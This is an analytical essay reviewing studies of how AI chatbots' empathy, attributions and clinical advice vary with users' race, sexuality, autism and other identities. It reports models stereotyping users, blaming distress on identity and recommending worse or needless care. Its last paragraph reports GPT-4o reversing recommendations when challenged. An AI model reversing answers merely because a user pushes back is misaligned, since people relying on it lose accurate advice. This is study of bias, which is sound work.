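The overall score is the average of the three parts, so a gap of 0.056 corresponds to a total gap of about 0.17 across them. This is equivalent to one reply in six scoring one level lower on one part. Few readers would notice such a difference in a single reply, though it could matter across millions of conversations. Black posters also received more replies, 17.3 on average against 5.6 for White posters, so they may have received more support overall.

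The paper argues that GPT-4 can amplify human bias, because replies to Asian posters scored 12% lower than replies to White posters when people wrote them and 17% lower when GPT-4 wrote them in a forum style. The 58 Asian and 47 White posts seem to me too few to support this conclusion. The researchers compared many combinations of group, model, prompt and score using ordinary t-tests, and mention no correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the differences would probably still be significant after a correction, since several p-values were below 0.01 and the gaps were mostly in the same direction. The weaker results, such as an overall gap with a p-value of 0.03, might not be.

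### The same posts with only the identity changed

The paper also reports a small paired test, which has had much less attention. The researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and made eight versions of each, presenting the writer as a Black or White man or woman, either outright ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or through a hint such as natural hair. GPT-4 answered every version in its forum style. For comparison, crowdworkers answered the same posts as if writing to a friend. The table shows the overall empathy scores.

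| Version of the post | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Black woman, stated | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Black woman, implied | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Black man, stated | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Black man, implied | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| White woman, stated | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| White woman, implied | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| White man, stated | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| White man, implied | 0.49 | 0.54 |

GPT-4's scores for the altered posts ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, while the crowdworkers' ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. A simple average of the four Black versions and the four White versions gives GPT-4 about 0.50 and 0.51, a gap of roughly 1%. The crowdworkers' averages are 0.41 and 0.46, a gap of about 11%, the same as on Reddit. I calculated these averages myself, and they were not tested in the paper. Two of GPT-4's scores fit the headline claim, since replies to women who stated their race scored 0.47 if they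 were Black and 0.55 if they were White. Among men who stated their race, though, the replies to Black men scored slightly higher.

MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* gives the percentages from the real posts, then describes the altered posts as the way the researchers evaluated bias. It says GPT-4 was generally less affected by the changes than people were, but gives no figures for this. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that changing "White" to "Black" in the same message made GPT-4 up to 15% less empathetic.

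### What could explain both results

A difference in topic could explain why the two experiments disagree, as with the invented support bot. Three of the 26 forums were for Black users, and they supplied almost 700 posts to the full collection. Many of the 253 posts that GPT-4 attributed to Black writers probably came from these forums, which might also explain why those posts received so many replies. People may use these forums for different purposes from the others, and someone joking about knotless braids needs less consolation than someone writing about self-harm.

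Another possibility is that GPT-4 responded to signs of race in real writing that the 11 altered posts lacked. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice based on dialect, but dialect can't account for much of the gap here unless the automatic classifier used by Gabriel and colleagues missed a great deal. It labelled only 80 of the roughly 12,500 posts as African American English. Even on r/BlackMentalHealth, it labelled 480 of 499 posts as White-aligned English.

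The paired test used only 11 original posts, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it covered only one of the five prompt styles. It also had no Asian versions, so the figure of 5 to 17% for Asian posters comes only from the comparison of real posts. A better test would change only the signs of race in the 253 real posts and compare GPT-4's new replies with its original ones. This would show whether the gap comes from the signs of race or from other differences between the posts.

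The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 wrote less sympathetic replies to posts it attributed to Black writers, but weak evidence that race caused the difference. GPT-4 might fail demographic parity while coming close to counterfactual fairness. If so, whether Black posters were served worse depends on whether their posts called for as much sympathy as other people's, which nobody measured.

### Culture, age and gender

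In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger paired test, though it did not cover race. They presented each of 300 short accounts of emotional experiences as the words of users with different backgrounds. They built 315 user profiles from eight cultural regions, four genders and six age bands, with some profiles omitting one or more of these attributes. Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote replies, which the researchers scored with EPITOME.

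They measured the effect of an attribute *a*, such as being over 55, in two ways. The simpler one compares replies to a user with only that attribute and replies to a user with no profile:

τ(a) = E[Y(s, a) − Y(s, ∅)]

Here *Y* is the empathy score, *s* is the account of the experience, ∅ means no profile, and E is the average over all accounts. The other measure compares profiles with and without the attribute when culture, age and gender can all appear together, as they do in real people.

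When user profiles included only age, Llama's exploration score for users 55 or older fell by 0.667, a third of the scale. When the profiles also included gender and culture, the score fell by 0.003. An audit that tested age alone would therefore have reported a serious problem that almost disappeared when the profiles included more information.

Malik and colleagues also report that all four models showed the least empathy to users from Confucian cultures, which include China and Japan. Their summary figures for Llama don't fit this finding well. Culture on its own changed the empathy scores by less than 0.08 in either direction, while gender lowered them by as much as 0.61. In the combined profiles, the effect of culture was always slightly positive. I would want the Confucian result tested further before treating it as an established gap.

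To check whether such differences could be justified as tailoring, the researchers compared the emotions that models attributed to each group with survey data and psychological research, and found only a loose match. For example, the models attributed especially low levels of anger to Confucian users, which the survey data contradicted. The vocabulary of the replies also suggests stereotyping. Llama was more likely to use "filial" and "piety" with Confucian users and "señora" with women, although every profile came with the same 300 experiences.

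A smaller study, *AI in Mental Health* by Varastehnezhad, Tavasoli and colleagues (2025), found hardly any differences between groups. The researchers asked eight models 20 questions about each of depression, anxiety and stress. They framed each question for a woman, a man, a young person, an old person, a university student and nobody in particular, which produced 2,880 answers. The framing changed the emotional tone only marginally, but the condition and the model both mattered a great deal. For instance, answers about anxiety scored 0.974 for fear, and Llama's answers were the most optimistic and joyful. The study did not include race, and its tools detect emotion in the words rather than empathy towards the user. Its questions were also requests for information, such as whether the person needs any tests, which leave less room for warmth than a personal account does.

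In several of these experiments, having a label seems to matter more than which label it is. GPT-4o Mini's empathy scores fell for nearly every profile Malik and colleagues tried. In Gabriel and colleagues' paired test, GPT-4 averaged about 0.505 on the labelled posts and 0.53 on the originals, a larger gap than the one between the Black and White labels. Fang and colleagues saw something similar when they added user profiles to a test of emotional understanding. Extra personal information may simply distract a model from what the person feels. If so, marginalised users could still receive less empathy, since they may have more reason to mention who they are.

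### When the model has the identity

Some research that people cite as evidence of bias against users assigns an identity to the model instead. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told a model, for example, that it was a White person, then asked it to predict, from 0 to 100, how sad a White or a Black person felt after a string of job rejections. They repeated this with 6,050 events and many racial, national and religious identities.

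The researchers averaged the predictions for each pair of identities, converted the averages to standard deviations, and subtracted the out-group figure from the in-group one. Three of the four models generally predicted stronger emotions when both identities matched. The average gap was 2.11 standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Qwen 2 7B and 0.77 for Mistral 7B. It was only 0.13 for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and was sometimes reversed for religion. In the basic test of race with Llama 8B, the gap was about 27 points on the 100-point scale.

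That is a large effect, but an ordinary support chatbot isn't told to be White or Muslim. The finding is more relevant to companion apps, where a character may have an ethnicity or a religion. Even there, Hou and colleagues measured only predictions about other people's emotions, so someone would still need to test what the character writes to users.

The same distinction complicates the claim in UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds* that GPT-4o showed more empathy when told that the person it was responding to was female. The article is about *Talk, Listen, Connect* (Roshanaei, Rezapour and Seif El-Nasr, 2024). According to the paper's September 2025 version, people and GPT-4o read true stories from students and rated how much empathy they felt for the storyteller, from 1 to 5. In one condition, the researchers told GPT-4o the gender of the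 human reader whose rating they wanted it to match, not the gender of the person who needed support.

GPT-4o rated its own empathy higher than people rated theirs (3.62 versus 3.23), and giving it a gender slightly widened the difference. The paper gives no separate results for female and male storytellers, so it doesn't support the university's claim, though an earlier analysis may have. GPT-4o's ratings of its own empathy also don't measure how warmly it would write to a woman.

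### How different readers judge the same replies

Empathy scores don't measure how readers react, so replies could score equally well across groups and still seem hollow to some of them. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on this. In the study, 116 people in the United States rated replies that eight small models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to invented people with post-traumatic stress disorder.

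Non-White participants rated the empathy of Claude's replies 3.81 out of 5 on average, and White participants rated it 3.53. Non-White participants also tended to rate the other models higher, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only about 40 participants were non-White, and the researchers had to treat them as one group. Men and women gave almost identical ratings. Some differences by age and education were significant but small. For example, participants over 60 rated one Llama model 3.66, and younger participants rated it 3.51.

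The study found no sign that non-White readers find chatbots' sympathy less convincing. But all the participants rated the same replies, so the study can't show whether chatbots write differently to different groups. The participants were also rating replies written to somebody else, and a person in distress might react differently to a reply to their own words.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Gabriel and colleagues' study directly on a 2026 model. In that study, GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4 in the same settings, so newer models are not necessarily more empathetic.

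Recent models write very different replies from older ones. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored four models on a broader measure of empathy, in which showing understanding and encouraging the person to say more raise the score, and habits such as rushing into advice lower it. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 averaged between 11.3 and 11.6, while the older GPT-4o averaged 8.6. The newer models' scores also varied less from reply to reply, and AI replies resembled one another much more than people's did.

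Scores this high and uniform make large gaps between groups seem less likely, but they could also hide a difference. If nearly every reply contains the expected sympathetic phrases, a scale based on those phrases can't distinguish replies that show an understanding of the person from those that don't.

The closest recent study is the November 2026 audit by Goel and colleagues, which includes Gemini 3.8 Flash. It found relatively small overall differences in the chatbots' safety behaviour towards users who disclosed marginalised identities and those who disclosed majority identities. The audit did not score empathy. Its more troubling finding concerns assumptions about the user's identity in otherwise empathetic replies.

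### Whether more empathy is better

A lower empathy score is evidence of worse service only if expressing more empathy helps people, which it probably does up to a point. Sharma and colleagues found that on TalkLife, a peer support network, people seeking support gave 45% more likes to strongly empathetic replies than to replies with no empathy. They were also 79% more likely to follow the person who replied after an empathetic exchange. These findings are correlations, and likes are a crude measure of whether a reply helped.

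The three parts of the scale also have different effects, which averaging them hides. Replies with strong exploration received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers. A good question may be less pleasant to read than a kind remark but do more to keep someone talking. GPT-4 scored between 0.02 and 0.12 for exploration in the paired test, so it almost never asked about the person's feelings. Most of its overall score came from emotional reaction, so the reported racial gaps are mainly gaps in expressions of sympathy.

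Increasing one kind of empathy can reduce another. When Ha and colleagues altered the internal activity of three models to make their replies more exploratory, exploration rose in all three, while emotional reaction and interpretation fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, exploration rose by 0.57 and emotional reaction fell by 0.23. If a chatbot asked one group more questions and offered another more sympathy, its overall empathy scores for the two groups could match despite the difference in support.

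Polished sympathy can also be generic. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) asked 500 people to rate replies from humans and three language models without knowing who had written them. People liked the AI replies, but these followed a template. There is also debate about whether warmth makes chatbots less accurate. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested system prompts ranging from a ban on emotional language to an instruction to put warmth above everything else, and argues that empathy is not to blame for lower accuracy. Even if that is right, a warmer reply isn't necessarily more useful.

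The wrong reply can even get a higher empathy score. In the earlier example of the two nurses, the practical help with shifts would mostly score 0, while the unprompted paragraph about prejudice would probably score 2 for interpretation.

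## When a chatbot blames distress on the user's identity

The nurse in the earlier example mentioned that she was Muslim because she wanted a sleep routine that left room for her prayers. She complained only about her shifts, but the assistant wrote a paragraph about prejudice, as if her religion were part of the reason she was unhappy. This is an *identity attribution*, a claim or suggestion that the user's identity causes their distress, when the user has not said so. Such replies usually assume that other people have made the user's life harder because of this identity. They rarely treat the identity itself as a fault.

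A chatbot can instead respond to the same disclosure by acknowledging the identity, for example by fitting the prayers into the routine. It can also ask whether the identity matters, perhaps by asking how people treat her at work, and she is free to say it doesn't. Either response could be justified tailoring. Attributing her distress to her identity is harder to justify because nothing in her message supports it.

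### Where the term "compassionate othering" comes from

Goel and colleagues call sympathetic replies that make this assumption *compassionate othering*. To "other" people is to treat them as different from an assumed norm, often because of a single characteristic. The researchers took the term from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), a study in which 124 German medical students finished a story about a 22-year-old man who visits a doctor with abdominal pain. For 71 of the students, the opening added that he had fled to Germany a year earlier.

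The students wrote kindly about the refugee. Their fictional trainees were twice as likely to be friendly towards him as towards the patient with no stated background. No story made the refugee reluctant or difficult, while 10 of the 53 stories about the other patient did. But the students also explained his illness differently. When the pain had a psychological cause, it was always his flight or its aftermath, whereas for the other patient it was stress at work, school or university. More than 80% of the patients with no stated background received a diagnosis, compared with roughly half of the refugees.

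These were invented stories, so they don't show how the students would treat real patients. The refugee's story also began with an extra fact about him, which the writers unsurprisingly used. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that giving the other patient a neutral detail, such as a hobby, might have made a better comparison.

### The same post with one sentence added

Goel and colleagues made such a comparison in their audit of chatbots. They collected 654 posts expressing suicidal thoughts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, and 153 posts from the same forum about loneliness or feeling unloved that did not mention suicide. They also used 500 posts about self-harm from a second dataset. They excluded posts that already revealed the writer's sexuality, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status.

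They then made 16 versions of each post. One was unchanged, and the other 15 began with a short added sentence, such as "I'm Black." or "I'm an immigrant." Nine of these sentences stated a marginalised identity, four stated a majority identity, and two said that the writer was a student or a teacher. Like the hobby, the student and teacher sentences show whether any personal detail would have the same effect.

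Six models answered every version: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4o mini, and four smaller models that anyone can download. The basic prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so chance can explain little of the difference between versions. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply presumed or suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of their distress.

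In one post, the writer was recovering from surgery, had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, and was worried about the rent and a relationship. When the post began with "I'm White.", the model's reply mentioned "the added stress of financial worries and relationship difficulties". When it began with "I'm an immigrant.", the same model's reply mentioned "the added stress of your immigration status and relationship challenges". The writer had not mentioned immigration status, and many immigrants have been citizens for decades. That sentence also left out the writer's worry about money. In another pair of replies, "shame about your emotions" became "shame about your bisexuality".

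Most replies did not attribute distress to the user's identity. On the r/SuicideWatch posts about suicide, Gemini did so in 4.6% of replies to writers with marginalised identities and 0.5% of replies to those with majority identities. On the self-harm posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen3.5 9B's rates for marginalised identities were almost the same, at 4.8% on the suicide posts and 8.9% on the self-harm posts. GPT-4o mini, MedGemma and Llama showed smaller differences in the same direction, while Phi-4 mini almost never attributed distress to identity.

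The table pools all six models. It shows how often they attributed distress to the stated identity in each set of posts, and how often they suggested a resource specific to that identity in reply to the suicidal posts.

| Sentence added | Attribution, suicidal posts | Attribution, self-harm posts | Attribution, lonely posts | Specific resource, suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 11.4% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
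| Trans | 3.5% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 19.0% |
| Black | 2.1% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 18.9% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Lesbian | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Bisexual | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 8.7% |
| Average of the nine | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Average of four majority identities | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.5% |
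| Teacher | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| No sentence added | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini attributed their distress to their identity in 14% of its replies to the suicidal posts and 34% to the self-harm posts. Yet across the six models, immigrants got an identity-specific resource in fewer than 3% of replies to the suicidal posts, fewer than 3% to the self-harm posts, and 4% to the lonely posts. Gay, lesbian, bisexual and trans writers were much more likely to get one, most often the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. This may be partly because those American helplines are well known. Muslim writers were the least likely of the nine groups to have their distress attributed to their identity, so the invented nurse's experience would be unusual for these models.

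Chatbots blamed distress on the user's identity about three times as often when replying to posts about loneliness as when replying to suicidal posts. Replies to suicidal posts may give more space to getting help and less to explaining why the person feels bad, though the researchers did not test this. If so, chatbots could blame identity more often in everyday conversations about loneliness or stress than in emergencies.

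### How far the audit can be trusted

The size of the effect depends on the baseline. The 1.9% rate is about nine times the 0.2% rate, but the judge also found identity attributions in 0.6% of replies to suicidal posts with no added sentence, and in 1.7% of Gemini's. Either the judge made mistakes or the models read an identity into these posts. Gemini made roughly three times as many attributions when the writer had a marginalised identity as it did on the unchanged posts. Attributions on unchanged posts barely affect the comparison for self-harm posts, where the pooled baseline was 0.0%.

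The audit also never added a sentence saying that the writer was born in the country or had no disability, so the figures for immigrants and disabled people have no direct majority comparison. Immigrants account for about a third of all attributions to marginalised identities. Without them, the average for the other eight groups is still well above the majority rate, at about 1.5% on the suicidal posts and 2.6% on the self-harm posts.

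One of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions, agreed with 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged, and found no attribution in the 25 unflagged replies.

With a sample that small, though, as many as one in nine unflagged replies could contain an attribution, so the true rates may be higher than those in the table. The judge also saw the added sentence, and may have been more likely to flag an attribution when the identity was marginalised.

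The added sentence is artificial too. People usually mention things for a reason, so a human reader might also take an abrupt "I'm an immigrant." as a hint about what is wrong. But the models hardly ever attributed the distress to teaching when the added sentence was "I'm a teacher.", which is just as abrupt and could easily explain exhaustion.

Common chatbot tests would miss this problem. The models' handling of suicide risk hardly varied with the user's identity, so a safety test would have shown little difference. A chatbot might even score higher on empathy for attributing distress to identity, and Goel and colleagues suggest that some improvements in measured empathy towards marginalised users may come from such attributions.

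### What ChatGPT writes to gay, bisexual and trans users

A smaller study tested the ChatGPT app itself. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that people had sent to therapists about depression, anxiety, self-esteem or the end of a relationship. They submitted each question in three versions: unchanged, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. ChatGPT 5.3 answered every version three times in March 2026, producing 450 replies.

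The researchers read the three answers to each version of a question and recorded whether a behaviour appeared in at least one of them. ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and for two in the straight version. It gave the identity unnecessary attention for nine questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and none in the straight version. A nine-to-zero split would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

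Acknowledgement and attribution need separate counts because the totals differ so much, at 39 and nine. For most of the questions, the coders thought ChatGPT mentioned the identity without making too much of it, but in the other nine they thought it overemphasised it. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT answered that "being gay can add an extra layer, even if things seem fine". It also described past rejection and the use of humour as a shield, neither of which he had mentioned. Another man wanted help with depression caused by chronic pain, and ChatGPT told him not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

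Some replies are difficult to classify. ChatGPT told a lonely woman who had recently been in hospital that "nothing about your identity as a lesbian is a problem here", but added that feeling misunderstood because of that identity can add to loneliness. The word "can" makes this a possibility rather than a diagnosis, but she had not raised the subject. The coders agreed on about 85% of their decisions before discussing the rest.

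Counting a question if any of its three answers showed the behaviour makes the behaviour look more frequent. Nine of the 50 questions is 18%, but if only one answer to each of those nine paid unnecessary attention to identity, the share of individual replies could be as low as 6% (nine of 150). The lower figure is close to Goel and colleagues' figures for Gemini, although paying unnecessary attention to identity is a broader category than blaming distress on it.

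A woman who had disclosed nothing about her sexuality asked ChatGPT whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication might be causing them. ChatGPT reassured her that being bisexual does not need to stop. Callihoo and colleagues treat her bisexuality as something the model invented. They opened a new chat for each test but do not mention turning off the app's memory, so information from an earlier test may have carried over. A copying mistake is also possible.

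ChatGPT's practical advice was broadly similar across the three versions, and it never refused to answer. It gave one incomplete answer, to a lesbian mother who asked how to help her severely depressed daughter. ChatGPT comforted her and offered practical strategies if she wanted them, though she had already asked for them. It answered the same question directly when she didn't mention being a lesbian. A single case doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows how a chatbot could focus on a user's identity instead of giving the help they asked for.

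### Advice to autistic users

A chatbot can also draw conclusions about a user from their group identity without using it to explain their distress. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied how models' advice changes when users say they are autistic. They turned 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, into choices between two actions. In one scenario, colleagues have invited the user for drinks after a tiring day, and the user asks whether to go or rest.

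Six models, all released by early 2025 or soon after, wrote variations on these scenarios and then answered them with and without a statement that the user was autistic. The study covers about 345,000 answers. Its measure of the change is

gap = |P(autism stated) − P(autism not stated)| / the larger of the two,

where P is the share of answers recommending a particular option. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline a social invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers when they said they were autistic and in 186 of 1,200 when they did not. The gap is therefore (892 − 186) / 892, or about 0.79. Across the six models, stating autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average.

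When users disclosed that they were autistic, most models also became more likely to advise them to stick with familiar things, avoid confrontation and stay at home instead of going on a date. Disclosure made little difference in the scenarios about low intelligence, meanness or honesty. Overall, it changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

To see whether stereotypes explained the changes, the researchers also tested how the models responded to users who stated the trait directly, for instance by saying they had poor social skills. The two statements often affected different scenarios, although they should have affected the same ones if the models treated "autistic" as a stand-in for the stereotype. The average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. The models seem to have become more cautious with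 autistic users in general, not just where a stereotype matched the situation.

It is less clear here than in the suicidal posts whether that caution is bias. Someone who mentions being autistic when asking for social advice probably expects it to matter, and Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring it could seem dismissive. They interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and objected that the model "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Another appreciated the caution because they did not want advice that would lead to burnout.

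Explanations written in a considerate tone could change people's minds about a model's advice. One participant thought the models were condescending after seeing a chart of the results, but viewed the advice more favourably after reading a model's explanation, which was about the autistic person's comfort. The explanation may have been a good one, but it could also make a generalisation about autistic people harder to notice, since an ordinary user sees the explanation and not the chart.

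The experiment forced the models to choose between two options and answer in a fixed format, which participants found unrealistic. A chatbot answering freely could recommend going for one drink and leaving early. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so the exact percentages probably don't describe current products.

### The case for mentioning discrimination

Discrimination makes people ill, and a chatbot that never raises it could fail the people it affects. Meyer combined the results of earlier studies and found that lesbian, gay and bisexual people had more mental disorders than heterosexual people (*Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations*, 2003). He attributed the difference not to their identity but to *minority stress*, the additional strain that stigma, prejudice and discrimination place on people. Counsellors have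 used this theory to design support for sexual and gender minorities, according to the Williams Institute's *Minority Stress Theory* (2023).

On this view, ChatGPT's remark about an "extra layer" is ordinary clinical knowledge. Someone who has spent years hiding a relationship may not connect the secrecy with their exhaustion, or may be afraid to bring it up. They could be relieved if a chatbot mentions it first. Goel and colleagues accept that such interpretations can help people put an experience into words.

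The usual answer is that a difference between groups doesn't explain one person's case. *Minority Stressors, Rumination, and Psychological Distress in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Individuals* (Timmins, Rimes and Rahman, 2019) cites research showing that the risk of anxiety and depression is over 1.5 times as high for lesbian, gay and bisexual people as for straight people. Suppose that 10 in every 100 straight people and 15 in every 100 gay people are depressed in a given year. Even if stigma causes the entire difference, it accounts for five of the 15 cases. The other ten people would have been depressed anyway, although stigma may have made their depression worse.

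This answer has limits, because some group differences are much larger. *Internalized Sexual Stigma and Mental Health Outcomes* cites an Australian survey in which 16% of same-sex-attracted people had attempted suicide, compared with 3% of heterosexual people. The same calculation would link 13 of every 16 attempts among same-sex-attracted people to this difference. If the chatbot knew only that a gay man had attempted suicide, minority stress would be a reasonable guess.

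But a chatbot usually has more information than that. The people in these studies had written about rent, surgery, chronic pain or a friend's death, and their own accounts are better evidence about their distress than an average for their group. Minority stress theory also concerns particular experiences, such as losing a job because of prejudice or having to hide a relationship. Only some members of a group have had these experiences, so the theory is a reason for a counsellor to find out what happened to this person.

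### Asking the person instead

Clinicians have a long-established way of asking about ethnicity. In *Anthropology in the Clinic*, Kleinman and Benson (2006) advise them to ask whether ethnicity matters to the patient, and then for the patient's own account of the illness: what they call it, what they think caused it and what they fear most about it. The clinician should ask "What do you call this problem?" rather than "What do Mexicans call this problem?"

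One of their cases closely resembles the paired reply about immigration status. A Mexican man in California with HIV was not bringing his four-year-old son, who also had HIV, to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed his culture gave him a different understanding of the disease. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment very well. He was a poorly paid bus driver who often worked late at night, and he did not have time to take his son to every appointment. The cultural explanation distracted the clinicians from a practical problem they might have been able to help with.

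A chatbot that blames distress on a user's identity could be right even if nothing in the user's message supports that explanation. Goel and colleagues added the identities to the posts themselves, so nobody can check whether immigration status troubled the person who was worried about rent. Their audit therefore counts explanations that lack support, whether or not they are true. A real user might welcome the same explanation as recognition or take it as a sign that the chatbot had not listened. The chatbot could ask whether the explanation fits, although someone who is afraid to discuss discrimination might still answer no.

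Asking whether a user's identity is part of the problem has its own risks. Kleinman and Benson warn that patients may find attention to cultural difference intrusive or feel singled out by it, and they acknowledge that good evidence for culturally informed care is lacking. A chatbot that asked every gay user whether being gay was part of the problem would still be treating gay users unequally. Kleinman and Benson advise the busiest clinicians to ask what matters most to the person about the illness and its treatment, which largely avoids this problem. A chatbot could ask any user a similar question, whether or not they had mentioned an identity.

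## Differences in clinical advice, stigma and crisis help

A chatbot that wrongly blames a user's distress on their identity may still give good advice, such as which helpline to call. If the advice is also worse, the harm goes beyond feeling misunderstood. Researchers have looked for differences by user identity in treatment plans, referrals and replies to suicidal people, and whether they find any depends heavily on the task.

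### Treatment plans for Black patients

The main evidence on race in psychiatry comes from *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), a study in *npj Digital Medicine*. It tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3 that runs locally, on ten hypothetical cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had one version that did not indicate the patient's race, one that implied the patient was African American, and one that stated it. Each model proposed a diagnosis and treatment plan for every version, and a clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 answers for bias.

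The diagnoses hardly changed with race, but the models often proposed inferior treatment when a case stated or implied that the patient was Black. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (Lutton, 2025) reports that the bias was worst for schizophrenia and gives two examples. One model put more emphasis on reducing alcohol intake only when the patient was Black. Another raised guardianship, in which someone else makes decisions for the patient, only for Black patients.

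A needless suggestion of guardianship is much more serious than a slightly cooler tone. But the study has only 120 answers, from four models given three versions of ten cases, so each model apparently answered each version once. The study therefore can't separate an effect of race from chance variation, unlike Young and Matthews' pain-management audit, which found no clear racial gap. If the psychiatric cases were evenly divided among the diagnoses, the schizophrenia result comes from two patients.

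The study also had no White patients to compare with the Black ones. Several of the empathy experiments suggest that any added label can change a model's answers, so labeling patients White might have produced some of the same difference. The raters scored bias by comparing the versions, so they probably knew which patients were Black. The result justifies a larger test, but it can't establish how often these models recommend worse treatment for Black patients.

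### More referrals for mental health assessment

A much larger experiment found a different problem. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, used 500 emergency department cases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. They made 24 versions of each, one with no social information and 23 that gave the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality, gender identity or a similar detail. Nine other models answered four multiple-choice questions about every version:

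- how urgent the case was
- what further tests the patient needed
- whether to admit the patient
- whether the patient needed a mental health assessment

For each model and question, the researchers calculated how far each group's average answer was from the average for patients described without social information, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average distance never exceeded 2.4% for urgency, tests or admission. For mental health assessment, it ranged from 2.2% for Gemma 2 9B to 25.0% for Qwen 2 72B, and was 22.2% for GPT-4o.

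Most of the large differences were extra referrals. The paper reports that models recommended an assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or those with no stated identity, and 41% more often for homeless patients. But Phi-3.5 mini recommended assessments somewhat less often for Arab and Asian patients.

In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the nine models did not recommend a mental health assessment when the patient's identity was not stated, but at least five recommended one when the patient was bisexual, gay or transgender. Two physicians reviewed the cases with this pattern and found no clinical reason for an assessment in any of them.

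Models also recommended an assessment when the patient with back pain was described as heterosexual, and the same happened in three of the paper's other four examples. The models seem to have treated any mention of sexuality as relevant. This explains only part of the effect, because LGBTQIA+ patients still got more referrals than heterosexual ones.

The version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 was larger, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. It found the same tendency to recommend extra mental health evaluations. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that some LGBTQIA+ subgroups got these recommendations six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. That figure is much larger than 32% partly because it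 compares the models' recommendations with clinical need rather than with their answers about other patients.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in answers about patients with digestive complaints. Ten models produced 136,000 answers about cases that each had 34 versions. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the comparison patients, and 1.49 times as high for patients on low incomes. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of the comparison patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean recommending one for about 27% of the other group.

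### Why more referrals can be a worse service

An extra referral is sometimes justified, since depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people. When the researchers challenged 40 of GPT-4o's recommendations, it often answered that these groups were more vulnerable and that doctors tended to overlook their mental health.

Another patient in Omar and colleagues' examples was 70, with a history of high blood pressure and severe chest pain spreading to the back. Those symptoms can mean a tear in the aorta, which kills quickly. Most of the models added a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, Black or homeless. Omar and colleagues warn that such recommendations could lead doctors to label a physical illness as psychological or divert attention from more urgent needs. The recommendations could also make patients feel stigmatised and less willing to come back.

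Someone who mentions being trans while asking a chatbot about back pain could have the same experience on a smaller scale. A suggestion to see a therapist is polite and probably harmless in itself, but it doesn't help with the back pain, and it implies that being trans is a symptom. This is similar to the identity attributions in replies to distressed users, except that here the assumption changes the advice.

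GPT-4o reversed its recommendation in 24 of the 40 cases in which it was challenged. The original recommendations may have had no good clinical basis, but chatbots also tend to change their answers when questioned, whether or not those answers were right.

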